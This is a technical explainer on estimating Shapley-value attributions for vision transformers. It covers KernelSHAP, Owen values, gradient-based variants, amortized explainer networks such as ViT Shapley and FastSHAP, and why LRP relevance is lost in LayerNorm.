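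Running each ordering backwards as well as forwards reduces sampling noise. When two patches have a joint effect, it is credited to the patch that appears later, so reversing the ordering credits it to the other patch. If patches interacted only in pairs, averaging the results from one ordering and its reverse would give the exact Shapley values. Interactions among three or more patches still leave some noise.

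### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP uses each run for all the patches at once. The weights in its regression depend only on the size of a coalition, and all the coalitions of $k$ out of $d$ patches together have a weight proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$. Instead of weighting coalitions afterwards, one can draw them with these probabilities and then treat all the draws equally:

1. Run the model on the empty and the full image to get $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(D)$.
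2. Draw a size $k$ between 1 and 195 with probability proportional to $1/(k(196-k))$, then pick $k$ patches at random.
3. Run the model with only those patches visible.
4. After $n$ such draws $S_1, \dots, S_n$, find the values $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(v(S_j) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S_j}\phi_i\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\phi_i = v(D) - v(\emptyset)$$

The draws concentrate on very small and very large coalitions. About 17% have exactly one patch visible or exactly one missing, while 0.17% have half the patches visible.

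The last step is ordinary linear algebra. Write each coalition as a vector $z_j$ of zeros and ones, and let $A$ be the average of $z_j z_j^\top$ and $b$ the average of $z_j\,(v(S_j)-v(\emptyset))$. The solution is

$$\hat\phi = A^{-1}(b - \lambda\mathbf{1}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}b - (v(D)-v(\emptyset))}{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\lambda$ enforces the correct total. The regression has 195 free values to determine, so with fewer than 195 draws it has no unique solution. Beyond that point, the sampling error again shrinks with the square root of the number of draws.

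Covert and colleagues found that each explanation needs more than 100,000 runs, which take over a minute and a half at 1,000 images per second. The same runs can be used for every class, because each one returns the probabilities of all classes and only the regression has to be repeated. But this is still too slow for thousands of images, and using fewer runs produces a heatmap that looks finished even though the values for its weaker patches are mostly noise.

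### Fewer, larger players

The usual way to save model runs is to use fewer players. For photographs, the players are often superpixels, which an algorithm such as SLIC forms by clustering pixels of similar colour and position. Blocks of patches are more convenient for a vision transformer, because they consist of whole patches and attention masking can still remove them. Blocks of 2 by 2 patches leave 49 players. A superpixel's border usually cuts through patches, so removing the superpixel means either painting over parts of patches or dropping whole patches that extend beyond it.

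Grouping patches also changes the Shapley values. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for "dog" when three patches are all visible and 0 otherwise. The patches play identical roles, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3. If the first two form a block, there are two players, the block and the third patch, and the output is still 0 unless both are visible. Each player then has a value of 0.45, so the block's value is less than 0.6, the sum of its two patches' original values.

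The discrepancy between a block's Shapley value and the sum of its patches' values can only come from interactions among three or more patches. When two patches have a joint effect, the block receives all of it if both patches are inside and half if only one is. Adding the patches' own values gives the same result. If a transformer combines evidence from many patches, as attention allows, a heatmap of blocks is not simply a blurred heatmap of patches.

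### Owen values

Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, keep the individual patches but restrict the coalitions. A patch can join any subset of its own group, while every other group is either completely visible or completely missing. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give a recursive formula for a tree in which each region $T$ splits into two parts. If player $i$ lies in the part $T_1$ and the set $Q$ is already visible, then

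$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\,T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

The other half $T_2$ is thus present half the time. When the splitting stops at a region, the players in it share its effect $v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)$ equally.

If the first split in the three-patch example separates the pair from the third patch, the third patch adds 0.9 when the pair is visible and 0 when it is missing, so its Owen value is 0.45. The first patch adds 0.9 only when the second and third are both visible, which happens in one case out of four, so it gets 0.225. The second patch gets 0.225 for the same reason. The pair's two values now add up to 0.45, the value of the block.

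SHAP's Partition Explainer, which the library offers for images, cuts the picture in half along its longer side, then cuts the halves, and so on. Each cut requires two model runs. Because the number of runs is limited, the explainer keeps dividing the regions that have received the most credit so far and leaves the rest coarse.

Rashid and colleagues show that the number of model runs needed for a full expansion grows about fourfold with each level. Their recurrence, $a(d) = 4a(d-1) + 2$ with $a(0) = 0$, implies that separating all 196 patches of a 224-pixel image takes up to eight levels and at most 43,690 runs. Going down to single pixels takes 16 levels and nearly three billion runs. Separating the patches this way takes far fewer runs than KernelSHAP and adds no sampling noise, but it gives the exact Owen value, not the Shapley value.

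This difference matters because the tree affects how much credit each patch gets. The three patches play identical roles in the classifier, yet the third gets twice as much credit as either of the others because it is in a group by itself. Owen values satisfy the symmetry axiom only within a group.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, consider this an advantage because they think the axioms for single players suit images badly. They argue that a pixel may have no effect as long as its neighbours are visible, so Shapley's rule for players without influence would wrongly give it no credit. But that rule applies only to players that have no effect in any coalition. If the pixel matters when its neighbours are missing, the ordinary Shapley value does credit it. The better argument for Owen values is that they need far fewer runs and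 avoid coalitions of scattered fragments, which makes the choice of tree important.

### Trees and shapes that follow the image

O-Shap begins with the segments between detected edges. It runs the model on each segment alone and merges neighbours with similar scores until one region covers the image. This is meant to keep the levels consistent, so that if a dog's face is enough for "dog", the larger region around it is too. Zhou and colleagues' proof that merging achieves this assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores, which classifiers don't guarantee. For example, if two halves of a face each score zero alone, their scores are as similar to that of a patch of sky as to each other, so the scores give no basis for merging the halves with each other rather than with the sky.

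O-Shap was tested on ResNets and another convolutional network, but not on a transformer. With ResNet50 on 50 ImageNet classes, its heatmaps overlapped the objects better than those of a SHAP baseline (a mean intersection over union of 0.34 against 0.28), but they matched bounding boxes less well (0.47 against 0.61). O-Shap took 2.5 seconds per explanation, compared with 3.7 for the baseline.

ShapBPT builds its tree from the image alone. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest

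$$\text{dist} = (\text{colour range})^2 \cdot \text{area} \cdot \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

where all three quantities refer to the merged region. Areas of uniform colour therefore merge early, and the outlines of objects tend to survive until the last merges. When the explainer later cuts the tree from the top, it should isolate an object in few cuts.

Rashid and colleagues checked this on an artificial model whose output is the visible fraction of the object, so the correct attributions are known. ShapBPT beat rectangular cuts with 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. This test is close to the best case for a tree that follows outlines. They also tested two transformers, Swin on 621 images and ViT-Base on 593. ShapBPT came first on every quality measure for Swin and did clearly better than rectangular cuts on ViT-Base. Two of the four measures were based on overlap with a human-drawn mask, which favours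 a method that follows outlines, whether or not the model relies on them.

MorphoSHAP makes the shapes themselves the players. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) describe the procedure in *MorphoSHAP*:

1. Threshold the image at each brightness level and collect the connected dark and bright areas, with their holes filled in.
2. Sort these nested shapes by area and discard any that overlaps an earlier one by more than half.
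3. Run KernelSHAP with the remaining shapes as players and a budget of 1,024 coalitions, painting the missing shapes mid-grey.
4. Label each shape by size and geometry, so that the explanation can read "a large elongated structure".

Each pixel in the heatmap gets the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it. Pixels outside every shape always stay visible, so the method cannot credit them. Prabhakaran and colleagues also expect the method to work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture.

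Their tests include a ViT-Base model with 16-pixel patches, and they compare several choices of player on it. In the table, each cell gives the deletion score (lower is better) and then the insertion score (higher is better):

| Players | ImageNet photographs | Galaxy10 (galaxies) | EuroSAT (satellite images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 superpixels, KernelSHAP | 0.291 / 0.818 | 0.117 / 0.809 | 0.350 / 0.598 |
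| Rectangular cuts, Owen values | 0.244 / 0.771 | 0.061 / 0.862 | 0.385 / 0.649 |
| ShapBPT | 0.215 / 0.866 | 0.067 / 0.833 | 0.309 / 0.573 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.165 / 0.892 | 0.106 / 0.889 | 0.102 / 0.872 |

ShapBPT outperforms rectangular cuts less consistently here than in its creators' tests. It does better on both scores for photographs, worse on both for galaxies, and better on only one for satellite images.

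MorphoSHAP looks much stronger than the other methods, but their results aren't directly comparable. Each step in its curves adds or removes one of its own shapes, while the other methods' curves use their own pixels or regions. A shape can cover more than half the image, so a single step may restore most of the prediction. This difference in scoring may explain part of the gap on satellite images.

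On the same transformer, MorphoSHAP took 0.16 seconds per image, ShapBPT 0.34 and KernelSHAP with superpixels 1.35. MorphoSHAP's average scores over three architectures were the same with 256 coalitions as with 4,096, and almost as good with 32. This is probably because most images have only a few shapes, and ten shapes form only 1,024 coalitions. Converging with so few samples does not show whether the shapes are the right units for a model that works on square patches.

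These comparisons also have the problems that come with painting over pixels. Rashid and colleagues and Prabhakaran and colleagues both used grey fill. Across photographs and satellite images combined, switching MorphoSHAP's fill from mid-grey to black lowered its insertion score from 0.875 to 0.786. An Owen tree made of whole patches could use attention masking and a surrogate instead, but its outlines would be rougher.

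### GradientSHAP

Gradients offer a way to avoid removing patches one coalition at a time. GradientSHAP starts from integrated gradients, a method that fades a baseline image into the actual one and adds up the gradient of the output along the way. According to Captum's *Attribution algorithms*, the documentation of a PyTorch explanation library, GradientSHAP adds random noise to the input, picks a random point on the path from a baseline to the input and computes the gradient there. It then averages the gradient times the difference between input and baseline:

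$$\phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a baseline drawn from a set of background images, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The SHAP library's version, GradientExplainer, uses 200 samples by default, far fewer than KernelSHAP's 100,000 runs. However, each sample also requires a backward pass.

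Its documentation describes the underlying idea as an extension of Shapley values to games with infinitely many players, and notes that integrated gradients differ somewhat from SHAP values. They differ because integrated gradients fade in every patch at the same time. Halfway along the path, the model processes a half-faded photograph, whereas a coalition shows some patches in full and leaves out the others. The two methods agree for a linear model. According to Captum, GradientSHAP approximates SHAP values under the assumptions that the features are independent and their effects add up.

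Neither holds for attention. Neighbouring patches are strongly correlated, and the weight on one patch's value depends on queries and keys from other patches. In an attention head with two tokens, the softmax reduces to $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the difference between the two logits. Suppose one patch raises $a$ from 0 to 4, and another raises the favoured token's value from 0 to 1, while the other token's value stays at zero. Together, these changes raise the output from 0 to 0.98.

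| | Patch that changes the logit | Patch that changes the value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Gradient along the path | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The path calculation credits the second patch with $\int_0^1 \sigma(4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.83$. The softmax is close to saturation for much of the path, so the patch that controls the attention gets too little credit. The totals agree, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

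Prabhakaran and colleagues report results on ViT-Base for plain integrated gradients, but not for GradientSHAP. On ImageNet photographs, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of all the methods they tried (0.137), but its insertion score of 0.654 was below those of all four choices of player in the table. This may be because the method ranks single pixels. Deleting scattered pixels can disrupt a prediction by covering the image in speckle, but the model has little to recognise when only scattered pixels are restored.

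### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the activations for an image with those for a reference image and traces the difference in output back to the input, layer by layer. For an activation function that acts on one number at a time, DeepLIFT multiplies by the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. DeepSHAP averages the result over many references. The documentation for SHAP's DeepExplainer recommends 100 to 1,000 background images and states that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on those images.

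Attention consists largely of operations with several inputs, for which that simple ratio isn't enough. The SHAP project's README describes a remedy, which is to linearise softmax, products and divisions with Shapley equations. For an attention weight $A$ and a value $V$ with references $A_0$ and $V_0$, the change in their product splits into

$$AV - A_0V_0 = \tfrac12(A - A_0)(V + V_0) + \tfrac12(V - V_0)(A + A_0)$$

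With a weight of 0.5, a value of 4 and references of zero, each factor is credited with 1, so the product of 2 isn't counted twice. This split is exact for one product, but chaining such steps through 12 blocks gives an approximation, because the Shapley values of a whole network don't generally follow from those of its layers.

The README calls the library's PyTorch support preliminary, and the documentation of DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer mentions neither attention nor LayerNorm. The library adds PyTorch support layer by layer. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of shap*, version 0.48.0 added support for the identity layer, which returns its input unchanged.

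A missing rule can produce a wrong explanation without stopping the program. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, from the genomics toolkit tangermeme, shows this with a convolutional network whose last step multiplies each logit by its softmax probability. The software had no rule for that step and treated it as linear, so the attributions missed the correct total by 0.66 to 1.40, depending on the reference. After the developers registered the step as non-linear, the error fell to about $10^{-7}$. According to SHAP's *Releases*, the library has automatically checked this total for PyTorch models since version 0.43.0.

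A correct sum is not enough for attention, however. The rule that tangermeme applied divides each output's change by the change in the matching input. When a softmax's three logits go from 0, 0 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0, the second logit rises by 1, but its weight falls from 0.33 to 0.24 because the first logit rises more. The rule therefore gives the second logit a multiplier of −0.09, as if raising it had lowered its own weight. The third logit doesn't change, so the division is undefined, even though its weight falls from 0.33 to 0.09.

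## Training a network to predict Shapley values

KernelSHAP starts from scratch for every image. After using 100,000 model runs to explain one photograph of a golden retriever, it uses another 100,000 on the next, even though the two explanations will probably be similar. Amortization exploits that similarity by training a separate network, the explainer, on many images until it can estimate the Shapley values of all the patches at once. Training takes a lot of compute, but each explanation then requires only a single forward pass.

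*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed how to train a network, called an explainer, to predict Shapley values without fitting it to true ones. Computing the true values for 10,000 images would take at least a billion model runs. The classifier was a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and the explainer scored each square in a 14 by 14 grid. The explainer took about 2.4 seconds to explain 1,000 ImageNette photographs, while KernelSHAP with the same surrogate took almost ten hours. Training the explainer took two and a half hours, about as long as KernelSHAP needed for 250 images.

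Jethani and colleagues could check their estimates against true Shapley values only on tabular data with 12 to 96 features. On three of those datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match their accuracy. For images, they considered the true values infeasible to compute and dropped the requirement that the scores add up to the right total. Covert and colleagues adapted the method to vision transformers in 2022 as ViT Shapley. They used attention masking to remove patches, restored the requirement on the total, and measured how far the estimates were from the true values.

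### The training loop

Training needs a finished surrogate, the copy of the classifier fine-tuned to handle missing patches. Its output for class $y$ is the value function $v(S)$. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a training image $x$ and a class $y$.
2. Draw a coalition $S$ with the same probabilities as in KernelSHAP.
3. Run the explainer on the whole image to get a raw score $r_i$ for each patch.
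4. Run the surrogate on the full and the empty image, and shift all the raw scores by the same amount so that they have the correct total:

$$\phi_i = r_i + \frac{1}{196}\Big(v(D) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_j r_j\Big)$$

5. Run the surrogate on $S$ and compare the rise in its output with the sum of the scores of the visible patches:

$$\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

6. Change the explainer's weights slightly in the direction that reduces this error. The surrogate's weights stay fixed.

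The shift in step 4 never moves the scores further from the true Shapley values. Every set of scores with the correct total lies on one plane, including the true values, and the shift moves the raw scores to the nearest point on that plane.

The two-patch model from the introduction has Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.25. Suppose the explainer's raw scores are 0.5 and 0.1. They sum to 0.6 instead of 0.8, so step 4 adds 0.1 to each, giving 0.6 and 0.2. If step 2 draws the first patch alone, the surrogate's output rises by 0.5, but the explainer predicted 0.6. The gradient step lowers the first score and, because the total is fixed, raises the second by the same amount. If step 2 draws the second patch alone, the prediction of 0.2 is correct and nothing changes. On average, the scores therefore move towards 0.55 and 0.25. At those values, the prediction for each patch alone is 0.05 too high, and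 the two corrections cancel.

### Why the true values are not needed

For one image and one class, the squared error averaged over all coalitions is what KernelSHAP minimises. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that, among scores with the correct total, only the Shapley values minimise it. The loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the explainer's weights, averages this quantity over images and classes. A network flexible enough to fit every image can therefore reach the lowest possible loss only by outputting the exact Shapley values for almost all of them.

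The surrogate's outputs for random coalitions thus replace the missing Shapley values as the training signal. Each output provides very little information about any one patch, but the network combines information from similar images. Covert and colleagues drew 32 coalitions per image in each of 100 passes through the data, or 3,200 coalitions per training image. KernelSHAP would produce only a rough estimate from that many. They also paired each coalition with its complement, a technique that speeds up KernelSHAP, and trained on all classes at once, since one run of the surrogate returns every class probability.

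### What the loss reveals about the error

Covert and colleagues proved that the loss limits the average distance between the predicted and the exact Shapley values:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi_\theta - \phi\big\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}, \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss of the exact Shapley values. It isn't zero, because additive scores can't reproduce the joint effects of patches. For $d = 196$, $H_{195}$ is about 5.85, so the bound is 3.42 times the square root of the excess loss. This factor depends only weakly on the number of players, and would be 2.99 with 49 blocks instead of 196 patches.

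The proof computes the curvature of the loss for one image, which is lowest at the Shapley values. Among scores with the correct total, the curvature is the same in every direction, so the squared distance from the Shapley values is exactly $2H_{d-1}$ times the excess loss. In the two-patch example, the average squared error is 0.005 at scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.0025 at the exact values of 0.55 and 0.25. The excess loss is therefore 0.0025, and with $H_1 = 1$ the formula gives $\sqrt{2 \cdot 0.0025} = 0.071$, which matches the distance between the two pairs of scores. The result becomes an inequality only when averaged over images.

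A small excess loss can still allow errors that matter. For an image with 196 patches and an excess loss of 0.0001, the bound on the error is 0.034, or 0.0024 per patch if the error is spread evenly. That is about half the average Shapley value of 0.0046 in the earlier example, where the probability rises from 0 to 0.9.

Nor does the bound guarantee anything about a single explanation. It limits an average, and a few badly wrong explanations can disappear among thousands of good ones. It also covers only images drawn from the same source as those used to measure the loss. If a hospital trains an explainer on radiographs from one scanner, a low loss there puts no limit on the error for another scanner's images. And since nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$, one cannot turn a measured loss into an error at all without computing Shapley values some other way. (Covert and colleagues themselves advise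 against using the bound as a measure of accuracy.)

But $\mathcal{L}^*$ cancels when we compare two explainers for the same surrogate. The explainer with the lower expected loss has the lower mean squared error, so a held-out set of images is enough to choose between designs.

### Design, accuracy and training cost

The explainer in ViT Shapley is itself a ViT-Base model. An extra attention block and three fully connected layers replace the classification layer, and each patch token yields one score per class. Covert and colleagues could start its training from the original classifier, from the surrogate or from a model pre-trained on another task, and the surrogate's weights worked best. They compared several designs on ImageNette by their loss on test images:

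| Explainer | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained transformer, frozen, no extra attention block | 4.351 |
| Pre-trained transformer, fine-tuned, no extra attention block | 4.351 |
| Pre-trained transformer, frozen, extra attention block | 4.339 |
| Pre-trained transformer, fine-tuned, extra attention block | 4.318 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 4.341 |
| U-Net (a convolutional network) | 4.338 |

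In the table, only fine-tuning and the extra attention block together gave a clear advantage. Without the extra block, the fine-tuned transformer did slightly worse than the one trained from scratch. These results support a narrower claim than Covert and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning is important. The differences look tiny partly because every number includes the unknown $\mathcal{L}^*$.

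ViT Shapley also beat the rival methods on insertion and deletion with explainers trained for ViT-Tiny, ViT-Small and ViT-Large classifiers. This suggests that the training works for both small and large models, though those scores do not measure how close the estimates are to the true Shapley values.

Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 random ImageNette images and compared the explainer's scores with the converged values. The correlation was nearly 0.8 for the true class and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 model runs to get as close to the converged values as the explainer did in one pass, and KernelSHAP with paired coalitions needed about 40,000.

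A correlation of 0.8 leaves visible errors, and these worsen the explainer's scores. On the same kind of test images, the converged values had a deletion score of 0.589, against 0.691 for the explainer (lower is better). The insertion scores were much closer, at 0.990 for the converged values and 0.985 for the explainer. The converged values' deletion score is uncertain by about 0.05 because it comes from only 100 images, but the difference in deletion scores is larger than that. So the explainer matches a very long KernelSHAP run but still falls short of the converged values. Covert and colleagues also trained explainers for bone X-rays and pets, but did not report this test for them.

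The training sets were small, with 9,469 photographs for ImageNette, 33,071 X-rays for MURA and 5,879 photographs of 37 breeds for Pets. Training the explainer on two consumer graphics cards took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA. Once trained, the explainer took about 10 milliseconds per image to produce scores for every class.

Whether to train an explainer depends on how many images need explaining. Converged KernelSHAP with paired coalitions took between 30 minutes and two hours per image, for 300,000 to 1.2 million runs. At that pace, the 40,000 runs needed to match the explainer take four minutes, so 19 hours of training save time overall only after about 285 images. Sampling is the better choice for a handful of images. Both methods need the surrogate, so the time spent training it doesn't affect the comparison.

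### Training on noisy labels

Two years later it turned out that the special loss was not essential. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, went back to the obvious approach of fitting a network to precomputed Shapley values, but used cheap, inaccurate ones. Let $\tilde\phi(x)$ be such an estimate. If it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi_\theta(x) - \tilde\phi(x)\big\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi_\theta(x) - \phi(x)\big\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

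where the noise term does not depend on the network. Minimising the error against the noisy labels therefore also minimises it against the true values. Suppose two nearly identical photographs have labels of 0.1 and 0.4 for a patch whose true value is 0.25. A network that must give both about the same score does best with 0.25. Noise slows the training down, but a systematic error in the labels would end up in the explainer. Labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, did in fact give poor results.

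The image experiments again used ViT-Base, ImageNette and 196 patches. The noisiest labels came from 512 KernelSHAP coalitions per image, and the network was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Across the label qualities tested, its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 coalitions, about ten times as many as the labels used. KernelSHAP is slightly biased at small sample sizes, but this does not seem to have hurt the results here.

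To equalize compute, the same experiments gave plain KernelSHAP 2,440 coalitions per image, the SHAP library's default for 196 features, and gave the amortization labels 2,257, leaving the remaining compute for training the network. Amortization had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, so anyone who has already run KernelSHAP on a few hundred images can add it as a last step with little extra compute. With equal compute, the noisy labels and the FastSHAP loss were about equally accurate. The main advantage of noisy labels is therefore simplicity, since any unbiased estimator can produce them and the training is ordinary regression. However, nobody can tell in advance how many coalitions the labels need for a given accuracy, and the method may fail if the labels are too noisy.

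### A small side network

ViT Shapley needs two more networks of roughly the classifier's size, the surrogate and the explainer. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) introduces AutoGnothi, which shrinks both. It freezes the classifier and attaches two narrow side networks, one as the surrogate and one as the explainer, with tokens of length 96 instead of 768. Each block of a side network receives the tokens from the matching block of the classifier through a linear layer. The side networks train on the same losses as in ViT Shapley, without sending gradients back through the classifier.

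| ViT-Base on ImageNette | ViT Shapley | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters, explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Training memory, one image at a time | 1,600 MB | 367 MB |
| Time for prediction and explanation | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.812 | 0.795 |

On X-ray and pet images, AutoGnothi's deletion scores were slightly better than ViT Shapley's and its insertion scores slightly worse. The differences are small on every dataset, so the savings seem to reduce quality only slightly.

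The best argument for freezing the classifier is that its predictions stay exactly the same. When the researchers instead trained one ViT-Base to both predict and explain, its accuracy fell by 4 percent and its explanations got worse because the gradients of the two tasks conflicted. Keeping the classifier frozen and training only a new output head preserved accuracy but also gave worse explanations. Even when the classifier is frozen, the Shapley values describe a surrogate with its own trained weights.

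The error bound from ViT Shapley shows that an explainer with a low loss also has a low error, but experiments are needed to show whether a network with 2.4 million trainable parameters can reach a low loss. *Gnothi Seauton* repeats the bound and wrongly presents it as a guarantee that a small explainer can match a large one.

### Models that explain themselves

Another line of work puts prediction and explanation into one set of weights and tries to avoid paying for explanations on every new dataset. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, work with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet twice, once on class labels only ($\theta_{\text{label}}$) and once on labels plus KernelSHAP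 explanations ($\theta_{\text{both}}$). The difference between the two sets of weights is what learning to explain has added. They then add most of it to a model that someone has fine-tuned on a different dataset:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + 0.7\,(\theta_{\text{both}} - \theta_{\text{label}})$$

The new model predicts a class from its class token and a score for each of the 49 image patches from the patch tokens, without training on any explanations from the new dataset. Across ten datasets, from car models to satellite images, average accuracy hardly changed (0.890 before, 0.886 after). The rank correlation between the patch scores and KernelSHAP's values rose from −0.15 to 0.20. Training directly on explanations from each dataset reached only 0.24, so the transfer achieved most of the gain that direct training did.

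Those correlations are low partly because the reference values are noisy. Yoshikawa and colleagues computed these values from 500 coalitions per image. When they repeated the calculation with new coalitions, the top ten patches from the two runs had an average overlap (intersection over union) of only 0.21, or three to four patches in common. The transferred model overlapped more with the reference, at 0.28, presumably because it had averaged out some of the noise, as in stochastic amortization.

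In a more worrying control experiment, they shuffled the explanations among the ImageNet images before training, so that a picture of a ship might come with the explanation for a spaniel. The resulting model still achieved 96% of the gain in rank correlation, but only 57% of the gain in picking the single most important patch. Much of what the model had learned was therefore a general pattern that fits many images, perhaps that patches near the centre tend to matter more than those in the corners. Training also rescales every explanation to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output. They rank patches roughly by Shapley value but do not estimate the values themselves.

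A model can also have additive scores without any Shapley targets. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) describes a medical classifier in which each class logit is the exact sum of contributions from the last block's patch tokens. By that block, each token contains information from all over the image, so its contribution doesn't come only from the patch at its position. Zhang and colleagues train a second network to trace the contributions back to the input, and they call the result approximate. Across four medical datasets, their insertion score exceeded their deletion score by 0.216 on average, compared with 0.055 for SHAP. However, they measured SHAP on an ordinary vision transformer and their own scores on the new model, so the gap reflects differences between the classifiers as well as between the explanation methods.

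### One black box explaining another

A sceptic might object that this method adds a second opaque network to the first. The explainer has as many layers as the classifier, and nobody can follow how it computes its scores either. If it has learned that dogs' faces usually matter, it may highlight the face even in a photograph where the classifier relied on the leash.

The explainer can be checked despite this objection, because a Shapley value is a fixed property of the surrogate and the image, and anyone can estimate it by sampling without using the explainer. One can pick some images at random, run KernelSHAP on them until it converges, and compare the results with the explainer's output. Covert and colleagues obtained the correlation of nearly 0.8 this way. At 30 minutes to two hours per image, checking 100 images takes two to eight days on similar hardware, which is practical once per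 explainer but not for every explanation.

Checking the explainer against a short KernelSHAP run proves little when two short runs barely agree with each other. The explainer should also outperform a fixed map, such as the average explanation over the training images, because a model trained on shuffled explanations can reach most of the attainable rank correlation.

The explainer is harder to trust on a single unusual photograph. With sampling, a second run with new coalitions gives visibly different values, which shows that the estimates are inaccurate, and more runs reduce the error. The explainer returns the same scores every time, so rerunning it neither reveals nor reduces its error. When one decision matters a great deal, as with a single patient's X-ray, it makes sense to use the explainer for a first look and then run the sampling.

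## Why relevance is lost in attention and LayerNorm, and a first repair

LRP doesn't need to remove patches or run the model many times, as SHAP does, but it has to preserve relevance through every layer back to the image. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies where relevance is lost in a transformer. The analysis starts from a simpler method, Gradient × Input, because it is itself a form of LRP and its losses are easy to calculate.

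### Gradient × Input as a relevance rule

Gradient × Input multiplies each input by the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to it:

$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The same formula gives scores at any layer inside the network. By the chain rule, the scores at a layer's inputs $x_i$ follow from those at its outputs $y_j$:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i}{y_j}\,R(y_j)$$

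This has the form of an LRP rule in which the fraction is input $i$'s share of output $j$'s relevance. In a linear layer, $\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ is the weight $w_{ij}$, so the share is $x_i w_{ij}/y_j$, which is the ε-rule with ε set to zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence and points out that the gradient version needs no stabilising constant because it never divides by $y_j$.

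For conservation, the shares of each output must add up to one. A quick way to check is to multiply all of a layer's inputs by a common factor λ. If the outputs then grow as $\lambda^k$, Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = k\,y_j \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sum_i R(x_i) = k\sum_j R(y_j)$$

A linear layer without a bias has $k = 1$ and conserves relevance. A bias doesn't grow with the inputs, and the relevance it absorbs never reaches the image. The product of two activations has $k = 2$, which doubles the total relevance. A layer whose output doesn't depend on the scale of its input has $k = 0$, which reduces the total to zero.

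### LayerNorm

LayerNorm is almost such a layer. Leave out its learned gain and offset, and take one token $x$ with $D = 768$ entries, mean μ and variance σ². With the small constant δ in the denominator, which many papers write as ε, scaling the token by λ gives

$$y_j(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda\,(x_j - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda^2\sigma^2 + \delta}}$$

Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = y_j - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\delta}\,y_j = \frac{\delta}{\sigma^2+\delta}\,y_j$$

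The same fraction applies to every entry, so it also applies to the total:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\delta}{\sigma^2 + \delta}\sum_j R(y_j)$$

For δ = $10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about one millionth of the relevance remains, so an incoming relevance of 10 is reduced to about 0.00001.

Relevance is lost because the scores cancel, so individual scores can still be large. Suppose a token has four entries, 1, 1, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let $f$ be the first entry of the normalised token. The relevance to distribute is then $f = 1$. Gradient × Input assigns 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0 to the four entries. The second entry gets a negative score because raising it would raise both the mean and the standard deviation, and each of these changes lowers the normalised first entry by the same amount. The scores sum to 0 instead of 1, but a heatmap of them can still show strong contrast.

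In a vision transformer, the backward pass meets the first LayerNorm right after the classification layer, before any relevance has reached a block.

### Attention

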